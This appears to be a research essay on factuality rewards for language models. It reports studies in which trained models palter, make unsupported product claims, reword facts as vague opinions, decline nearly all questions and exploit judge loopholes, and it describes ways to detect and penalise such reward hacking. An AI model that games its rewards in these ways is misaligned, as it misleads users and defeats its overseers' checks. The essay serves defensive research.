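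Vague wording can raise an answer's factual precision. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) had models rewrite claims from biographies to be less specific, for example by changing "born in 1943" to "born in the 1940s". All the rewriting models raised the biographies' FActScore, even though the paper checked only the claims that the Core filter kept. Models told to aim for higher accuracy wrote less specific claims. But the models were asked to be vague, so the results don't show that a model would learn vagueness from a reward.

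### Evidence from training on preferences

The best measurements of evasive and misleading language come from models trained to please users, with no score for factual accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. Its main test uses 1,200 shopping conversations in which the user sees only the prices of three products, while the assistant also has a full or partial list of their features. The researchers compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after preference training for user satisfaction, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge the replies.

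In one conversation, a user wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, Llama-3-8b correctly named the two models that had one and gave the price of the cheaper, $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the list didn't specify that model's filter.

The table shows the reported increases after training. The advice test covers 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as financial advisers and car salespeople.

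| Test | Unverified claims | Paltering | Weasel words | Empty rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 55.6% | 57.8% | 26.8% | 39.8% |
| Advice | 9.4% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Political questions | 4.2% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 6.1% |

People found these categories hard to apply. Ten participants rated each of 30 replies from the advice test, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.03 to 0.18, not far above chance. The o3-mini judge matched the majority on 90% of replies for unverified claims but only 70% for paltering. When at least 80% of participants agreed, the judge always matched the majority. Its instructions list "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so it may have counted some honest hedges as weasel words.

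Another result depends less on such judgments, because the researchers controlled what the assistant knew. When the list didn't show whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, the share of Llama-3-8b's answers claiming that it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to answers when asked directly, changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues conclude that training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

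They also estimated how much each kind of language harmed the users' purchases. After training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. Harm from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after), and weasel words no longer had a measurable effect. A fact-check added to a preference score should catch many of the unverified claims, but it will miss paltering, which did the most harm after training.

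In this experiment, the facts were checked less because users couldn't see the products' features. Training moved the replies toward bold claims about those features. A reward that checks facts closely and opinions only weakly should have the opposite effect, so we can't use these percentages to predict how often a model would turn facts into opinions.

### Evidence from training on factual scores

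No published experiment appears to have counted how often a model trained on claim-level rewards rephrases facts as opinions. Researchers have instead measured related behaviors, such as making the true but irrelevant or trivial claims described earlier.

In the experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a binary reward left biographies with far fewer false claims and about as many correct ones. The model may have deleted the false claims, as the researchers wanted. It could instead have turned some of them into remarks such as "her early career was formative". An extractor that skips opinions would produce the same figures either way, so claim counts can't show which happened.

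Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case of omission in FAITH, a training method meant to improve factuality in general. Biographies from the model trained with FAITH contained 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 from the original model, yet they had the highest precision of any method tested. The model omitted so much because FAITH's training examples were very short answers and its reward favored brevity, not because claims were scored one by one.

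*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies bluffing on logic and coding tasks. Its reward gives a model credit for claiming without proof that a statement can be derived or that a program is correct, even when the claim is false. Models that were better at producing checkable proofs bluffed less. This fits the calculation for S5, where rewording is worthwhile only when the model is unlikely to get the rate right. Rewording differs from bluffing, though, because it removes a definite claim instead of making one without support.

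We therefore expect models to reword claims as opinions because of the incentive and these related effects. This seems likely enough to guard against, but nobody knows how common it is.

### Checking what an opinion implies

The most direct countermeasure is to extract the factual claim behind an opinion. "Refinancing may be worth a look" implies that new loans are cheap enough for the savings to cover the fees. If the extractor adds that claim and the verifier rejects it, T goes back to 4 and the score to 0.60, so the model gains nothing by rewording.

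An extractor used to find hidden facts will also mistake honest judgments for factual claims. Rajendhran and colleagues give examples in which VeriScore extracted interpretations such as "The chimney symbolizes an unreachable goal" and marked them unsupported. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 extracted claims, both annotators judged that 24 were not claims.

In the mortgage answer, the extractor might turn S7 ("If the debt costs you sleep, paying it down is better") into the claim "Paying down debt improves sleep". If the verifier found no support for that claim, the score for the version with the correct mortgage rate would fall from 4/5 (0.80) to 4/6 (0.67). The model could regain the lost points by deleting S7, which may be the most useful sentence for an anxious borrower.

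A narrower rule would limit this damage by letting the extractor add an implied fact only if most readers would infer it and the recommendation would change if it were false. The suggestion about refinancing meets both tests. S7 already states its condition, and only the user can say whether that condition holds.

### Rewarding informative answers

A designer can also reward answers for containing more information. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures informativeness as the total number of facts in an answer, correct or not, and separately measures the share that are correct. Counting facts discourages omission but not vagueness, because "Mortgage rates are 6.4%" and "Mortgage rates have moved a lot lately" each count as one fact.

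A checklist can require a specific fact, such as the current mortgage rate. Suppose the rate is one of five required facts, and the reward adds half the share of those facts that the answer gets right. If the mortgage answer already covers the other four, stating the correct rate adds 0.1 to its reward.

| Version of S5 | F/(T + 1) | Checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
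| "Refinancing may be worth a look" | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| The correct rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The correct rate now beats the vague suggestion by 0.15 instead of 0.05, but the checklist also encourages guessing. Before, stating a rate was worthwhile only if the model had at least a 75% chance of being right. Now a 50% chance is enough, so a model that is 60% sure scores better by giving a figure that is wrong two times in five than by staying vague. Giving partial credit for "I'm not sure of today's rate, so ask your lender" would reduce the incentive to guess, as would scoring the model's stated confidence.

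The source of the checklist matters too. Li and colleagues base theirs on verified facts from the starting model's own answers, so the list doesn't require facts outside the model's knowledge. But if the starting model never gives the right mortgage rate, the rate won't be on the list, and the model isn't penalized for leaving it out. For advice, someone who knows what the decision depends on should write the list.

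### Charging for unverifiable content

Another option is to deduct points for sentences that evidence can't settle. *FactBench* (2024) shows how this can penalize style. Its checker counts undecidable claims against an answer's precision. Llama 3.1 405B had more of these claims than any other model tested, and its precision was close to or below that of the smaller 70B version. The researchers read 30 of the cases with the largest gaps and found that the larger model used more subjective words, such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known".

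A flat penalty on statements the checker can't confirm discourages useful judgments as much as dispensable ones. Removing "solid" from a description of a guidebook does no harm, but an adviser sometimes needs to call a fee excessive or a plan risky. The penalty also applies to true facts that few web pages mention, which is also a problem with counting "not enough evidence" as wrong.

Even a small penalty on evaluative sentences can lead a model to delete useful judgments. Suppose each evaluative sentence lowers the reward by 0.02, and beating the reference answer raises it by 0.10. The model then increases its expected reward by deleting any evaluative sentence that raises its chance of winning by less than 20 percentage points. It would probably keep the recommendation but might delete S7. It would keep the vague suggestion about refinancing if that sentence made the judge sufficiently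 more likely to prefer the answer.

It would be better to penalize only vagueness about a fact that the decision depends on, such as the current mortgage rate. Open admissions of not knowing the rate should be exempt, or the penalty will discourage the honesty it was meant to protect.

### Weaker incentives and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend weakening a distorted incentive, but that can backfire here. Suppose the designer halves the weight on precision, and the judge prefers the answer with the false rate because it sounds more decisive. That answer scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and the reworded one scores 0.375. The model no longer gains by rewording the false claim because it now scores higher by keeping it.

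Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design are more promising. They find that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. By analogy, one model could write a list of relevant facts under a strict factual reward, and a second could use the list to write the advice under a preference score. The first model would write no opinions, so it couldn't hide a claim in one, and a verifier could flag any fact in the advice that wasn't on the list.

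This would restrict the second model's judgment. If the list left out the fee for early repayment, the second model would have to leave the fee out too or get a new list. The second model could still choose facts that give a misleading impression. But the preference judge would have the full list, so it could detect, for example, that the advice to buy stocks left out the 2008 crash.

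## Testing a combined reward before and during training

Nobody knows how often a combined reward leads a model to present facts as opinions, so a designer has to test each new reward for this problem. The easiest tests use handwritten answers and come before training. During training, the designer measures the model's answers at regular intervals. Afterward, the designer uses different tools and some human readers to check whether the improvement is real.

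### Edited pairs before training

A designer can make a test pair by changing one thing in a good answer. Suppose a corrected mortgage answer gives the true rate on new mortgages (6.4%) and warns about fees for early repayment. The designer can score it alongside each of these edited versions.

| Edit | What the score should do | Problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the rate with "Refinancing may be worth a look" | Fall | The model can gain by rewording facts as opinions |
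| Delete the warning about fees | Fall | The model can gain by leaving out what the user needs |
| Add "Share prices can fall" | Not rise | The model can gain by padding |
| Change 6.4% to 4.8% | Fall | The verifier misses false figures |
| Rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning | Stay about the same | The score depends on style |

The last two edits are controls, and researchers have used both to test factuality measures. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an earlier project, GO FIGURE, that inserted increasing numbers of errors into summaries and checked whether scores fell. Two measures based on word overlap sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) made edits that preserved the meaning and found that all six measures it tested were sensitive to them to some degree.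 As another useful control, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) appended phrases with no factual content, including a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with its source.

The designer should score each pair with the whole reward, because its parts can offset each other. Suppose the corrected answer makes five claims, and all pass. The precision term F/(T + 1) from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward is then 5/6, or 0.83. Deleting the warning about fees lowers it to 4/5, or 0.80, as it should. But if the shorter answer wins a comparison that the full one lost, the preference term adds 0.10, and the worse answer scores 0.07 higher overall.

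In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for models that search for evidence and cite it by editing answers and checking whether the score fell. In one edit, they replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the model had never retrieved. They tried up to eight replacements on each of 593 questions and counted a failure if the highest-scoring replacement scored at least as high as the original. The edit lowered the score by 0.49 on average, but the reward still failed on 6.7% of the questions. A designer should therefore report how often the reward fails as well as the average change in score.

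Strengthening one penalty, for citing passages the model hadn't retrieved, eliminated these failures. A larger set of penalties brought some back, and the edit raised the reward on 3.4% of questions. This could happen because replacing a citation triggered one penalty but removed another from the original answer. In one case, the edit lowered the reward by 0.39 when only the single penalty was strengthened. Under the larger set, it also removed a 0.80 penalty, for a net gain of about 0.41. Rerunning every pair is therefore worthwhile whenever the reward changes.

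Even if none of n independent pairs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.5% for 593 questions and 5.8% for 50 handwritten pairs. The limit for handwritten pairs applies only to the kinds of edits the designer thought to try.

### Which flaw the model will find first

A flaw in the reward affects training only if the model produces answers that exploit it. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the strengthened penalty, the behavior the penalty targeted appeared in only 18 of 58,368 training answers.

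Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure called exposure, which multiplies how often the starting model produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, using language models to judge the answers. The flaws were 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a single opening brace and the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote these on its own, so they first taught it to produce each one at a chosen rate.

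In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

Suppose the starting model, when giving advice, replaces a needed figure with a vague suggestion in 8% of its answers, and the reward fails to penalize this in half of the test pairs. Multiplying these rates gives an exposure of 4%. If the model adds trivia in 3% of its answers and the reward fails to penalize it 90% of the time, the exposure is 2.7%. The designer should fix the vague suggestions first, even though the reward is worse at penalizing trivia.

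This estimate should include hard questions, because in the experiment the model exploited flaws only on problems it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. There, a worthless answer that fooled the judge was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforced it strongly. The equivalent for advice is a question whose facts the model rarely gets right.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a different flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later became the main exploit. The prediction may also be less reliable for factual rewards, where a single trick adds much less reward.

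### What to measure during training

During training, the model should regularly answer the same set of perhaps 200 questions, none of which it trains on. Comparing answers to the same question over time matters because differences in difficulty between questions can hide a link between higher scores and false claims. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using checklists of criteria for medical and science answers. When they pooled all the medical questions, higher scores did not seem to go with more false claims, because hard questions had both low scores and many errors. When they compared answers to the same question over time, higher scores did go with more false claims.

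Each of these measures can reveal a problem, but each can also change for a harmless reason.

| Measure | Failure it can show | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | Omission if it falls, padding if it rises | The model's style changed, and the extractor splits the new style differently |
| Share of sentences with no claim | Facts reworded as opinions | The answers give more of the advice users wanted, or the extractor misses facts in lists |
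| Hedged sentences | Vague wording that no evidence can refute | The model admits doubt where it should |
| Abstentions | Declining to answer to avoid errors | The model doesn't know, and says so |
| Share of claims that are relevant | True but off-topic facts | The relevance judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Length | Padding, or a judge that favors long answers | The answers cover more of the question |

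A second measurement can often separate the two explanations. If hedged claims are wrong much more often than unhedged ones, the hedges are informative. If abstentions rise while the number of correct answers stays about the same, the model is mostly declining to answer questions it would have got wrong.

A model rewarded for declining can quickly learn to decline almost every question. Amatya and colleagues re-ran KnowRL, a method for factual questions that gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with a probability p of being right expects 3p − 1 points from answering, so on these points alone it does better to decline whenever p is below two-thirds. In one run that skipped the method's initial supervised training, the share of questions the model declined rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 97% in the last. With that stage included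 and the published learning rate, the share stayed at about 0.2%, so the points alone did not determine what the model learned.

It also helps to have stronger judges score the answers at each check, without using their scores in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then got worse, although there was no sign in its training reward of when to stop.

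*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, notes that the stronger judge's errors may change as the model changes. This can also cause a gap between the two sets of judges, and human readers are needed to rule it out.

The designer can test the monitoring by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model extra reward for a known trick, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. An AI agent that compared answers from different points in training estimated when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. For a model that gives advice,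 a designer could add a small bonus for the phrase "many experts say" in a short trial run and see whether the chosen measures reveal that the model is exploiting it.

### When precision rises and less is checked

Here is an invented run on 200 advice questions, with counts averaged per answer. The last row uses a second extractor that also lists factual claims implied by opinions.

| | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
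|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentences containing a claim | 14 (70%) | 13 (65%) | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) |
| Claims checked | 20 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Claims supported | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Factual precision | 75% | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Hedged sentences | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Abstentions | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Relevant claims | 85% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Wins against the starting model | 50% | 54% | 56% | 57% |
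| Precision with the second extractor | 73% | 81% | 71% | 67% |

Someone who watched only factual precision and the win rate would let this run continue. The first 100 steps look like real progress, since unsupported claims fall from five to three per answer while the number of supported claims stays the same.

After that, supported claims disappear too. By step 300, only 30% of the sentences contain anything the verifier can check. The answers are as long as before and the model rarely declines to answer, so it must be replacing the missing facts with something else. The increase in hedged sentences suggests that the replacement is vague wording.

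The second extractor's counts suggest that the answers are becoming less accurate, rather than shifting to good advice with more judgment and fewer figures. It finds 21 claims per answer at both step 100 and step 300, but the evidence supports 17 of them at step 100 and only 14 at step 300.

The second extractor might instead be extracting factual claims from sentences that only state opinions, so people should read pairs of answers to the same question from steps 100 and 300. If they find facts reworded as opinions, the designer should return to the model from step 100, fix the extractor and resume training. A rule set in advance would have caught the problem sooner. For example, the program could pause training when the share of sentences with a claim falls 10 percentage points below its starting value, which happens here by step 200.

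### Different tools and human readers after training

By the end of training, the model may have adapted to its extractor, verifier and judge. The designer should replace them one at a time and score both the starting model and the trained model with each replacement. If the improvement shrinks with a new extractor, the model may have learned to write claims the old one missed. If it shrinks with a new verifier, the model may have learned to trigger false positives in the old one. The improvement can also shrink because the tools follow different rules and search different sources. Reading the claims on which they disagree is the best way to tell this from exploitation.

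The new judge should also have different instructions, because a judge using the same checklist can miss problems that the checklist barely covers. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they rated overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant, and nearly three times as long. About 90% of the checklist points were for including something, and few were for avoiding errors.

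Small improvements may be noise. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extractor twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time. Scoring everything twice shows how much scores can differ by chance, and training the model more than once shows how much results vary between runs.

Finally, two people should each read a sample of perhaps 100 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include both randomly chosen answers and answers on which the automated tools disagree. The readers should look up the facts and ask what each answer left out that would change the user's decision. If the readers often disagree, the question may be too vague to show whether the model has improved.

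### Five factuality methods tested again

Most published results for factual rewards come from the teams that designed those rewards. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported the first independent reproduction of five training methods. They started by repeating each method in a setup close to the original.

| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Correct facts in biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
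| FLAME | Wins against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in a score combining precision and detail | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted trivia questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward | Precision in biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its final stage | Change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

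None of the methods' results were reproduced in full, though some of the gaps have ordinary explanations. The FLAME team had not released its reward models, so the new team used substitutes and a newer judge. The FactAlign run left out some of the original training data, and the model its designers had released did improve on its starting point by 2.7 points. The KnowRL figures come from a released model and match the original results well, but that model declined to answer 93% of the questions. It answered two of 500 correctly, compared with nine before training.

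The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on biographies, other factual requests and two sets of short questions. No method significantly beat the original model overall. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers were nearly empty. Training with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward produced a small but significant gain on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, in one score that combined precision and detail and counted only relevant claims. The same training lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.6% to 23.1%.

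Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision for every method that produced long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other requests. One model trained with the precision term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do, and its answer scored 0.93 for precision.

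The 36% figure given earlier for biographies with supported but irrelevant claims comes from a later run with the full reward. That run's biographies averaged about 1.1 such claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model, so training did not make the problem worse. The filter was also too strict. When two human annotators agreed on a label, they confirmed 99% of the claims the filter kept but only 55% of those it removed. The real loss of precision is therefore probably smaller than 4 to 15 points.

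These results don't refute Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' much larger gains, because the new run used 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The team had predicted a far smaller gain. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies, compared with 21.2 originally, and by 2.8 on other requests, compared with 19.5. These gains are roughly a tenth of the original ones, in proportion to the training steps, but they are small enough to be noise, and the reward hardly rose during the run. *Only Say What You Know*, which also re-ran claim-by-claim training, found a clear gain on a Llama model.

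The comparison is also limited because the team trained each method once, on one small model, and usually for less time than its designers did. The results give good reason to doubt that the published gains carry over easily to a new setup, but they don't show what the methods can achieve with full training.

### Adding penalties as new tricks appear

The tests above tell a designer when to stop and repair a reward. Dynalize, which Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, makes repairs while training continues. It works with a preference model, and each cycle has four steps:

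1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, labeled by whether the preference model scored them above or below their group's average.
2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers and may write one new penalty, provided the habit appears in at least two groups.
3. A smaller model checks every new training answer against all the active penalties, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
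4. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counseling and creative writing. The preference model had learned from psychologists' choices for counseling and from readers' preferences between stories for creative writing. The researchers measured quality with benchmarks that played no part in the reward.

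| Reward | Counseling (1–6), best | Counseling, final | Writing (0–100), best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Dynalize prevented most of the decline. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize, but two other judges found similar differences in counseling.

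The team also tried to repair the counseling preference model directly by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies that showed which habits to avoid. When they trained the counselor again, quality still rose and then fell, and most of the counselor's tricks were new. The new list of penalties included one for curt replies such as "Talk soon." Many of the earlier penalties had targeted wordiness, so the added pairs may have taught the preference model to favor brevity too much.

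The penalties can also be gamed, because a language model decides whether each one applies and the model being trained may find wording that this judge misses. A habit can also return after its penalty expires. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45. Rare tricks are harder to catch. A trick that appears at random in 1% of answers will show up in two different groups in a sample of 32 only about 4% of the time, compared with 84% for a trick in 10% of answers.

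For advice, the larger risk is that penalties discourage useful content. The counseling list included penalties for hedged disclaimers and for explaining why a technique works. An adviser under similar penalties might drop the "probably" from a stock forecast or leave out the reason for keeping an emergency reserve. Neither experiment included a fact-check, so nobody knows how such penalties would interact with a factual score. Before activating a new penalty, the designer could test it on the handwritten pairs and on some good answers that contain a necessary hedge or explanation, and reject it if it lowers the scores of those good answers.
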